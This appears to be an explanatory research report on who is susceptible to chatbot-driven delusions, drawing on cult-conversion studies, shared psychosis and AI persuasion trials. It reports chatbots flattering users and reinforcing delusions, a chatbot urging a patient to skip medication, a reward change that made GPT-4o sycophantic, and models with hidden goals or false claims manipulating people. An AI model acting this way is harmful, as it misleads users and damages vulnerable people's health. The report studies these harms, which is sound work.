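No trial here reports delusions, psychotic symptoms or hospital admissions as an outcome, and none lasted longer than about a month. Researchers could hardly assign people to use a chatbot heavily for months if they expected it to harm them. They could instead assign some existing heavy users to a less sycophantic version and see whether fewer of them have breakdowns. Such a trial would need about 470,000 people in each group to detect a fall from one breakdown per 10,000 users to one per 20,000, and only the companies that run the chatbots have that many users.

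## What cult recruitment and shared psychosis show about susceptibility

Researchers have studied other forms of intense influence for much longer than they have studied chatbots. In the 1970s, new religious groups worked hard to convert young adults, and since 1877 psychiatrists have described people who adopted the delusions of someone close to them. Researchers in both fields have argued about whether the people affected were unusual or were ordinary people in an unusual situation.

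### A thousand workshop guests

The Unification Church regards its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, as the Messiah. Its Western members, often called "Moonies", were mostly in their twenties, and some gave up good career prospects to sell flowers and hand out leaflets in the street. Newspapers and worried parents blamed brainwashing. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested that explanation in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984).

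In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), Barker recalls tracking over a thousand guests who signed up for the church's residential workshops in and around London in 1979. The church had nearly complete control of the setting. Barker's *In God's Name* describes a weekend cut off from the outside world, where guests could barely talk to each other without a member present and often had someone with them even on the way to the bathroom. According to Sexton's *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (1984), a review of Barker's book, members also smothered guests with affection, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important facts about the church.

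Sexton reports that 10% of the guests joined for more than a week and that only 4% were full-time members two years later. Most of those who joined and then left chose to leave. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential recruits in the United States at around the same time, and Barker calls his results "remarkably similar" to hers.

Barker tested the strong claim that the environment alone determines who converts. Her figures clearly refute it, but they don't show that the weekend workshop had little effect. By Sexton's figures, the church had about 500 full-time members in Britain, or roughly one adult in 90,000, while one in 25 workshop guests was still a member after two years. Much of that gap must exist because people who give up a weekend for a religious workshop are already interested, but some of it is probably due to the workshop.

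*Rethinking AI Psychosis* makes a similar argument about chatbots, reasoning that if they could induce psychosis by themselves, there should be far more cases by now, given how many people use them. This counts against the idea that using a chatbot is enough to make someone psychotic. But the argument has the same limit, because it doesn't rule out that chatbots make a small minority ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

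### What set the joiners apart

Barker also wanted to know who the 10% were, so she compared joiners with guests who did not join and with people of similar age and background who had nothing to do with the church. BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, lists questionnaires from 224 British members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 people who had applied to attend.

The joiners were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and often wanted a religious answer to the world's problems. Sexton notes that they tended to come from happy homes and were not markedly suggestible. British members had more in common with the British comparison group than with American or other European members.

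Two other differences were more revealing. Joiners had tended to go through a "dip" in happiness and self-confidence at a later age than normal. And when Barker asked about their ideals at the time they met the church, the answer that best distinguished joiners from everyone else was that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. Both sound more like a stage of life than a disorder, which supports the view that vulnerability is temporary. Idealism probably lasts longer, but no safeguard would treat it as a warning sign.

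Galanter found more distress than Barker did. For the 1979 study *The "Moonies"*, his team gave a 216-item questionnaire to a representative sample of 237 members. The members scored lower on general well-being than people of the same age and sex, and recalled significantly more neurotic distress from before their conversion. About 30% had sought professional help for emotional problems, and 6% had been hospitalized for them. A safeguard that covered only people who had sought such help would have missed about 70% of the members. They may have remembered being unhappier than they were, because converts have a reason to see their earlier lives as worse.

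Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviews the wider research and reports that psychological tests had found little sign that converts or former members were abnormally weak. Some clinical psychologists disagreed, believing they could recognize a "cult-induced psychopathology". Even if they were right, an illness caused by membership would not help predict who will join.

The best-known account of joining gives most of the weight to circumstances. John Lofland and Rodney Stark published it in 1965, after Lofland had observed one of Moon's first small groups of American followers. They proposed seven conditions for full conversion. The first three describe what the person brings along: lasting tension in their life, a habit of seeing problems in religious terms, and a view of themselves as a seeker. The other four concern the encounter:

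- The person meets the group at a turning point, such as after losing a job or leaving college.
- They form an emotional bond with one or more members.
- Their ties to people outside the group are weak, or those people are too far away to object.
- They spend a great deal of time with members, usually by moving in.

Many people who meet the first three conditions never join anything, because they don't happen to meet a group at the right moment or make a friend in it. But Lofland and Stark developed the model mainly from people who had converted, so it can't show how many others met all seven conditions and did not convert. Barker's main criticism of the field is that few researchers used comparison groups. She points out that some of their explanations would seem to apply to all young adults. Press stories about chatbot users also lack comparison groups. Many mention a separation, a lonely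 month or a run of bad nights, but millions of users experience these things and come to no harm.

The evidence suggests that a recent low point, a lack of direction or a new friend in the group predicted who would join a cult better than a psychiatric diagnosis did. The comparison is rough because it compares British findings about mood and aims with American figures on treatment.

Barker's *In God's Name* shows how much circumstances can change a person. "Amy", a well-educated woman in her early twenties from a privileged background, went to a yoga class because she saw an advertisement. The group that ran it also worked with orphans and disaster victims, which appealed to her conscience, and she eventually moved in. Its leaders cut her off from her family, separated members who became close friends, and told her not to intellectualize when she expressed doubts. She later went to prison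 for her part in an attempted hijacking. Barker finds no single moment at which Amy changed. Amy also believed the group's guru spoke to her in dreams, although Barker notes that he almost certainly didn't know she existed. It is not surprising that some people build relationships with chatbots, which reply within seconds, when a follower can build one with a man who never answers her.

### The dispute over brainwashing

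According to Barker's review, those who explained cult membership as something done to a helpless victim were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, including the clinical psychologist Margaret Singer, while most sociologists rejected the idea.

Much of the evidence on Singer's side came from former members, especially those whom "deprogrammers" had kidnapped or locked up until they renounced the group. These people described their groups much more harshly than those who had left by themselves. *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims* adds that the theory appealed to people because the alternative was hard to accept. If a son had joined freely, he seemed to have rejected his family's values along with its religion. Relatives of a deluded chatbot user may likewise find it easier to blame the software than to accept that he is ill. (OpenAI has the opposite incentive.)

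In 1983 the American Psychological Association (APA) set up a task force under Singer to study deceptive and indirect persuasion. *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association* (Amitrani and Di Marzio, 2000) quotes the memo that proposed it. According to the memo, the fundamental issue was "whether or not certain people need to be protected from coercive psychological techniques". Anyone at high risk should be warned, and the public in general might also need protection. The task force therefore faced much the same choice between targeted and universal protection that chatbot regulators face now.

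Most members of the responsible APA board thought the task force's draft report was good when it reached them in late 1986, according to Thomas (1986) in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*. After four reviews, the board rejected it. Its memo to the task force, which both sides have quoted ever since, says that the report "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary" for the association's approval (American Psychological Association, 1987). One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognized theoretical concept and explained nothing. The other, Jeffrey Fisher, complained that the task force had only flawed research and anecdotes to work with. He found no data to support its statement that a significant percentage of cult members are clearly harmed.

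The board rejected one report but wrote in the memo's last substantive paragraph that it did not have enough information to take a position on the brainwashing theory. Critics of the theory later cited the memo as proof that the APA had declared the theory unscientific, which Amitrani and Di Marzio show is wrong. The APA had also signed a court brief against the theory in February 1987, but it moved to withdraw from the case the following month, according to the dates in CESNUR's *Documents on Brainwashing Controversies and the APA*.

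Both sides could have been partly right. Singer's critics showed that people could resist the pressure, but it could still have persuaded some who would never have joined otherwise. Her supporters had evidence that some members suffered, but could not say how many, or whether anyone could have identified them beforehand.

### Delusions that two people share

Psychiatry has a much closer parallel to the delusional spiral. In 1877 the French physicians Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux*, or "madness for two", in which two people share a delusion. *Folie a Deux*, a modern case report, lists their three criteria: a more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive one; the two live closely together without outside influence; and the delusion is somewhat plausible because it draws on their common experience, hopes and fears.

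Psychiatrists now call the person who already has a psychotic disorder the primary and the other person the secondary. *Folie a deux* (Haqqi, Ali and colleagues, 2012) describes their relationship as one of domination and submission. In the classic account, the secondary is an ordinary person in a very unusual situation. If that is right, separation alone should cure the secondary.

In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases of shared psychosis and distinguished four types. In imposed psychosis, the classic form, the secondary (the person who takes on the other's delusion) gives it up soon after the two are separated. In communicated psychosis, the secondary resists the delusion for some time but then keeps it even after separation. In induced psychosis, someone who is already psychotic adds another patient's delusions to their own. In simultaneous psychosis, two predisposed people fall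 ill together, and neither is clearly the source. Only the first type clearly fits the idea of a healthy person misled by someone else.

Modern cases have weakened the classic account further. In *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, Arnone and colleagues reviewed cases published from 1993 to 2005 and concluded that secondaries, whom earlier writers had considered mentally sound, could be "extremely vulnerable" to mental illness or already have one. Separation was inadequate treatment in many cases. Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005) likewise state in *Folie à deux* that most patients need several treatments, including antipsychotic drugs and psychotherapy.

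This evidence probably overstates the role of predisposition because of how cases come to light. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* notes that the literature consists almost entirely of case reports, and that a psychiatrist may treat the person who first had the delusion without learning that anyone else shares it. A wife who drops her husband's delusion a week after he goes into hospital may never become a patient, while one who remains deluded probably will, and her case is more likely to be published. The published estimate that shared psychosis accounts for 1.7 to 2.6% of psychiatric admissions also misses people who never become patients.

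Family cases are also hard to interpret, since relatives may share genes as well as a home. Isolation was part of Lasègue and Falret's definition of shared psychosis, so finding it in most cases doesn't show that it causes the condition.

A Spanish case shows how little a medical record may reveal. Alvarado Dafonte, Soldado Rodriguez and Coca Cruz (2021), in *Folie a deux. On the subject of a case identified during confinement*, describe a 47-year-old woman who came to an emergency room with her husband. Both believed their neighbours were watching them and meant them harm, and they said two of their children believed it too. Only the woman heard voices, which suggests that the delusion began with her. Yet she had no psychiatric history, so a safeguard that relied on one would have missed even the most obviously ill person in the household.

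Shared psychosis used to be a separate diagnosis in the main manuals, but *Rethinking AI Psychosis* notes that neither the DSM-5 nor the World Health Organization's ICD-11 lists it as one.

### "Technological folie à deux"

In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots. As in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, agreement makes the user more certain, which then draws more agreement. Dohnány and colleagues add that the chatbot's side of the conversation also drifts, because the user's messages become part of the text from which it produces later replies. They call this process bidirectional belief amplification.

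Dohnány and colleagues think the basic mechanism applies broadly, but that people with mental health conditions are probably at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and then have fewer chances to check an idea against other people's views. The paper also cites research by OpenAI and MIT in which heavy use was associated with loneliness and emotional dependence, mainly because of the most isolated participants. This again suggests that a person's circumstances matter, although isolation could be a cause of heavy use, an effect of it, or both.

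In a test of the loop, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talked to each other for ten turns about a worrying social event at work. One played a user, whose level of paranoia varied between conversations. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions. Over 300 conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

The result shows that this model adapts to a paranoid partner in ways that could do harm. It is much weaker evidence about people, because the "user" was also a language model and may have been more compliant than a human. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

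### Measuring the loop in real conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* looks for the same loop in logs from 19 people who had delusional episodes. Its statistical model estimates the probability $P$ that the next message will endorse a delusion:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \sum_{m}\beta_m z_m$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speaker's baseline. Each $z_m$ is a running total of earlier delusional messages from one source, which rises with each such message and fades with every turn. $\beta_m$ measures how strongly that total affects the speaker. The two sources for each speaker are the other party's messages and the speaker's own, so there are four pathways in all.

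The table gives the half-life of each influence, measured in turns by the speaker it affects. The last column shows each pathway's average contribution as a multiplier on the odds of a delusional message.

| Pathway | Half-life | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's earlier messages on the chatbot | 2.5 turns | 3.0 |
| User's earlier messages on the user | 2.4 turns | 1.5 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user | 0.8 turns | 1.5 |
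| User's messages on the chatbot | 0.5 turns | 1.3 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot then kept the delusion going by staying consistent with its own earlier messages. Its influence on the user was weaker at first than the user's influence on it, but lasted longer. With no delusional messages so far, a typical user in the sample had about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion in the next message. The chatbot's average influence alone would raise that to about 7%. That increase is modest for one message, but some of these people sent thousands, and their own earlier messages also made them more likely to endorse a delusion.

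In classic shared psychosis, one person is the source of the delusion and the other comes to accept it. In these conversations, both sides contributed. Users often introduced abrupt shifts, while the chatbot did more to sustain the delusion. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, nearly twice the rate for users.

The model also provides a little evidence that, even among people who had all spiralled, some seem to have been much easier for chatbots to influence than others. A user one standard deviation above the mean was about three times as responsive as a user one standard deviation below it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* emphasizes that the chatbot's effect on users varied much less from person to person, in absolute terms, than the users' effect on the chatbot, but the average effect on users was also much smaller. Relative to the average, the chatbot's effect varied slightly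 more, with a standard deviation of about 50% of the mean compared with 42%. With only 19 people, these estimates are very uncertain.

These findings don't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. In the model, a chatbot's messages help to predict what the user will write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. But a sleepless night could produce some of that pattern by making the user's ideas stranger for hours, if the chatbot's messages reflected the change first. Because all 19 people had spiralled, the logs can't show what sets them apart from users who didn't.

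### A patient and his chatbot

Psychiatrists have already borrowed from the treatment of shared psychosis. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a 19-year-old whose treatment had stalled after six weeks. He was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, and told a peer-support worker that Noah was "the only person that understands me". When he worried about his antipsychotic, Noah repeatedly supported his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

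Before his psychosis, his only psychiatric history was social anxiety, for which he had seen a school counsellor. He had delusions before the reported chatbot use began, so in *folie à deux* terms he was closer to the primary than the secondary. But the chatbot may have kept him ill by undermining his treatment.

His doctors avoided arguing about whether Noah was right. They talked with him about the relationship and pointed out that the advice to stop his medication had put his health at risk. He agreed to delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only for short supervised tasks and join an in-person group for people with social anxiety. Over about three months his conviction weakened, and he began to say that the chatbot had misled him.

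His recovery doesn't show that separation worked, because the doctors also switched him to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had daily doses to skip. Still, the plan makes sense given the chat-log model, in which the strongest of the four pathways was the chatbot staying consistent with earlier messages. Deleting the history removes those messages.

### Where the comparisons break down

In shared psychosis, the primary has a delusion and holds on to it, but a chatbot has no delusions. Dohnány and colleagues say they use "belief" only as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character with beliefs. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* objects to comparing chatbots with primaries for this reason. Lasègue and Falret considered the primary insane and the secondary merely absurd, but the AI is not insane, and the user may be more than absurd. The difference matters for susceptibility because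 a secondary can acquire a delusion just by living with the wrong person. A chatbot more often builds on an idea the user brought up, so what a user already finds plausible probably matters more.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* also suggests that some of the people in press reports may have had acute and transient psychotic disorder, which begins suddenly, often without an obvious trigger, and clears up within weeks or even days. If so, some of them would have fallen ill without a chatbot. But they would be no easier to identify beforehand, since many would have had no earlier episode on record.

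The comparison with cults has a different weakness, which is that the 90% of guests who resisted Moon's church are a poor guide to how many people would resist a chatbot. The church taught everyone the same doctrine and expected converts to give up a great deal, so guests could reject it because they didn't believe that Moon was the Messiah or didn't want to leave university. A chatbot has no doctrine and no group for the user to join. It can adapt what it tells each person to what that person already half believes, and the user doesn't have to give up a career.

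Other differences make a chatbot the weaker influence. The church surrounded its guests with friendly people who all agreed with each other, while a chatbot is a single voice that the user can switch off. Barker mentions Solomon Asch's experiments, in which students often agreed with a roomful of people who gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of lines. They were far more likely to answer correctly if one other person did. Most chatbot users have someone who could contradict the chatbot, although Brooks's brother tried this and failed.

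The workshop also lasted only a weekend, and most guests then went back to people who had never heard of the Divine Principle, the church's scripture. A chatbot is available at any hour, even when the people who might object are asleep. This also makes it harder to separate the user from the chatbot. Doctors can separate a deluded husband from his wife by admitting him to hospital, but the Danish man who believed he was protecting Europe from tariffs kept writing to ChatGPT from his psychiatric ward.

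## Whether persuasion works mainly on identifiable people

Randomized trials give little support for the idea that arguments persuade only a recognizable minority. If that were true, a safeguard could target that minority and leave everyone else alone. Researchers can assign people at random to an argument, which they could not do with a weekend at Moon's church, but the trials measure effects much milder than a delusion.

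### Persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that nearly everyone who receives new information shifts their views at least slightly in its direction. He is arguing against the theory of motivated reasoning, some versions of which predict that people twist unwelcome evidence until it confirms what they already thought. Coppock (2016) searched 20 experiments for any group whose views moved away from the information and found none.

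In the 2021 draft of the book, Coppock distinguishes a strong claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak one, that it doesn't backfire. He accepts that the strong claim is easy to refute, but thinks the differences between groups rarely matter politically. A typical op-ed or advertisement shifts opinion by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of that shift remains after ten days.

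The draft's main example is an op-ed by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Among people recruited online, it moved Republicans 1.13 points toward a flat tax on a seven-point scale, and Democrats 0.54 points. Among policy professionals in and around Washington, the shifts were 0.52 and 0.29 points respectively. All four groups moved in the same direction, including the professionals. But the online Republicans moved about twice as far as the online Democrats, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The shifts were therefore "parallel" in direction more than in size.

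Even so, a factor of two is small for targeting. A policy that flags 5% of users would cover most of the harm only if those users faced more than 19 times the risk of everyone else.

Coppock's groups are mostly political and demographic, which limits what they show about vulnerability. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), Jamie Druckman objects that Coppock's book does not explore differences in people's ability and motivation to think an argument through, which some theories of persuasion treat as important. Andrew Little points out that the experiments generally show everyone the same information, and that people's views might diverge if they see different information. A sycophantic chatbot gives each user different information, so two users could form opposite beliefs even if they would have responded the same way to the same message.

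### What an average can hide

As in the sycophancy trials, a small average shift could come from nearly everyone or from a few people. An experiment can't observe this directly, because the same person can't both read and not read the op-ed. Researchers can only compare average effects between groups, and these comparisons are less precise than the overall result. If $\mathrm{SE}$ is the standard error of the overall effect and a group makes up a share $p$ of the sample, the standard error of the difference between that group and everyone else is roughly

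$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{\mathrm{SE}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

A trial measures the difference between a group's response to persuasion and everyone else's less precisely than it measures the average effect. The standard error is twice as large if the group makes up half the sample, and 4.6 times as large if it makes up 5%. A trial needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations. It needs about 66,000 to have the same chance of detecting that 5% of people move by 0.2 standard deviations while the rest move by 0.1.

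Small trials can also suggest differences that don't exist. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people on advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign. On average, the advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One result in May was nearly half a point in the opposite direction to the one intended, and one in October was more than half a point in the intended direction. But the results varied no more than sampling error would produce with weekly samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people. If journals had published only the most extreme results, theorists would have had to come up with explanations for them. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

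### Chatbots that argue a case

Few trials of AI persuasion are large enough to find a small susceptible group. The largest in this report is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a given position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points out of 100. In a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

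The number of factual claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The claims were often wrong, however. When OpenAI's GPT-4o of March 2025 used this strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This kind of persuasion doesn't depend on an obvious weakness in the listener, since taking evidence seriously is usually a good habit.

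People are poor at noticing a persuader's false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied. The study covers 18,978 conversations and shows that AI is more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups.

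That last result is weaker evidence that everyone is susceptible than it seems, because it compares AI with human persuaders. Someone whom anyone could easily persuade would change their views a lot in both conditions, so the AI would have no unusual advantage with that person. The subgroup results show that AI's advantage is widespread, but not that everyone is equally easy to persuade.

### Messages tailored to the person

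In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing the models. The simplest gave the model the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it, and the others also used demographic and political details. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average and never by more than one point. If different people were persuaded by very different arguments, a chatbot that knew something about its user should have been much more persuasive.

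Other trials have found larger effects from personalization. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) mentions a trial in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent.

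Recent experiments on personalized persuasion have had mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalized appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse in both. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a warm manner and replies fitted to the user's context each made a chatbot less persuasive, but combining them counteracted the loss. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies still use generic messages.

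A small gain from tailoring suggests that the same arguments work on most people. It doesn't show that people are equally persuadable, because a very suggestible person might yield to the generic argument too. The models in the largest trial also had much less information about their users than a chatbot with months of stored conversations has.

### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracies

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that conversations with an AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI dialogues. Costello, Rabb and colleagues have since applied the approach to theories that are still developing (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language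 models*, 2026).

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method also works in reverse. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. When the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 if the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 if it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this version in both directions. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour after GPT-4o argued for it.

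This study also has the best evidence on who is easiest to persuade. Costello and colleagues used a machine-learning method that searches many traits at once for those that predict a larger effect. They measured the effect as the difference in belief change between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it. The difference was 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter.

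People therefore differ considerably, but even the most resistant quarter moved. If the two middle quarters fall evenly between those figures, the most movable quarter accounts for about 35% of all the movement. A safeguard that protected only that quarter would miss the other 65%, and it would have to identify the quarter first. The choice of theory mattered about as much as the person, since the gap was 38.7 points for the idea that 9/11 was an "inside job" and 18.3 for an Area 51 cover-up. (Participants chose their own theories, so some of that difference may reflect who chose which.)

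### Traits that predict susceptibility

Three smaller sources provide evidence on particular traits. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tests whether a short lesson on how language models work protects people from AI persuasion. *When AI Persuades* (2026) examines how much people trust misleading AI explanations. Velez and colleagues compare groups within an eight-week field experiment.

| Trait | Result | Source |
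|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 5.4 points more movement per standard deviation of trust | Costello and colleagues |
| Trust in the chatbot platform | Effect of 0.060 standard deviations in people who trusted it and 0.021 in others; difference not significant | Velez and colleagues |
| Trust in AI | No significant link | *Train Yourself as an LLM* |
| Frequent AI use | 4.2 points less movement | Costello and colleagues |
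| Education | 1.6 points less movement among the more educated | Costello and colleagues |
| Knowledge of the issue | AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with less knowledgeable people and 5.4 with more knowledgeable ones | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) |
| Self-reported AI literacy | No significant link | *Train Yourself as an LLM*; *Personalized to Persuade* |
| Age | No reliable link | Costello and colleagues |
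| Age | People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong explanations about as much as right ones; older groups trusted them less | *When AI Persuades* |

Trust in AI is the strongest candidate for a trait that identifies persuadable people, though only the largest of the three studies found a significant link. It would be hard to base a targeted safeguard on trust, because a conversation can change it. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy, and by 0.37 among those whose chatbot argued against it. A user who starts out wary could become more trusting, and so easier to persuade, over weeks of agreeable conversation.

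The two age results could both be right, because one measures whether people trusted a wrong explanation of a single answer and the other measures whether they changed their minds about a conspiracy. The evidence is too limited to justify an age limit on protection, but it also doesn't show that young adults are safe.

Costello and colleagues do not report results for loneliness or psychiatric history, so the trials provide little evidence about the people whom supporters of targeted safeguards worry about most.

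### Manipulation in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, studied settings more than personal traits. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them to one option. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

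The model had the most influence over investments and the least over health. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tested its chatbot only on British adults discussing politics could therefore misjudge the risk elsewhere. Because different people took part in each setting, the study can't show whether the same person is cautious about supplements but easily influenced about investments.

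Some of the models had explicit instructions to manipulate, for instance through fear, guilt or false urgency. In the policy experiments, they used such tactics in 30.3% of their replies, compared with 8.8% for models that had only the hidden goal. Yet both groups of models usually had about the same influence on people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind. A regulator enforcing the EU's ban on harmful manipulation could therefore learn little about a chatbot's influence by counting its manipulative phrases.

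The experiments did not cover mental health, companionship or romance, which Akbulut and colleagues name as settings for further study. These settings are the closest to many of the reported delusional spirals.

### From a changed opinion to a delusion

A person whose belief in a conspiracy rises from 55 to 69 points has changed her mind without losing contact with reality. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, only 7% of people who heard the case for a conspiracy moved 40 points or more toward it. When a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails ended at 10%. A belief that changes in response to contrary evidence like this is not a delusion by the DSM-5's definition.

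Arguing for a conspiracy also had little effect on what people were willing to do. In the last of the four experiments, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguing for a conspiracy raised the share who would publish a post in its favour by less than 9 percentage points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant, whereas arguing against one cut that share by 23.9 points. Brooks, by contrast, acted on his belief by contacting the National Security Agency.

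Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 debater study again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but it doesn't show what happens when someone talks to a chatbot every day.

Velez and colleagues come closest to testing that. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and, after four weeks, randomly assigned some to a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic fit the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

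This is partly because basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people with the persuasive chatbot never saw it mentioned. A company that wanted to steer its users in secret would face the same problem. But Brooks kept raising his theory himself, so he had no such protection. The field experiment also used a chatbot that disagreed with people, while a user in a delusional spiral usually has one that agrees.

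Being easy to persuade may also be different from being prone to delusion. Someone prone to psychosis might need very little persuasion to adopt a strange belief and then be very hard to persuade out of it. The trials therefore support the claim that a chatbot can mislead people with no particular weakness, but they can't establish that it could make any of them psychotic.

Making everyone harder to persuade would also have a drawback, because openness to persuasion lets accurate arguments correct false beliefs. The 15-minute lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM* reduced AI persuasion, but according to the paper, it might also weaken the effect of good advice, such as encouragement to exercise.

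Changing the chatbot can avoid much of that trade-off. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracies by just 4.6 points when promoting them, but still lowered belief by about 11 points when arguing against them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies, and belief in them fell by 14 points among people who talked to it. Even with the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o could still raise belief by choosing true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. The "factual" sycophant in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues misleads its user in the same way.

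## What protections for every user would look like

Training is the most direct way to protect every user, but it can go wrong, as it did in April 2025. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT treated all of its users, then reversed the change within a week, and it did not have to identify anyone to do either.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, had reached everyone by 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the evening of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

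OpenAI's training rewards models according to a weighted total of several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen:

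$$r = r_{\text{main}} + w\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Suppose the main signal scores a correcting answer 0.3 points above an agreeing one, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 0.8 points higher. If $w$ is 0, the correcting answer scores 0.3 higher overall. If $w$ is 0.5, the agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher, even though the main signal hasn't changed. In the formula that Shapira and colleagues use, with $\beta$ = 2, training would cut the odds of agreement almost in half in the first case and raise them by about a fifth in the second.

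OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the update's sycophancy. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It has since made voluntary promises to add such tests, to block launches over personality problems even when the user data look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate ratings.

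Withdrawing the worst version of a model is far from enough to make the model safe. Users lost very little in the rollback, but it only restored the GPT-4o of a few days earlier, and Brooks asked his question about pi on 6 May, a week after the rollback.

### Warmth and plain instructions

A friendly manner can make a model less accurate even if nobody rewards it for agreeing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the chatbot's replies in real conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and trained five models on the results. The warm models answered factual and medical questions wrongly 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Scores on general tests of knowledge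 and mathematics barely changed for most models, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the loss of accuracy.

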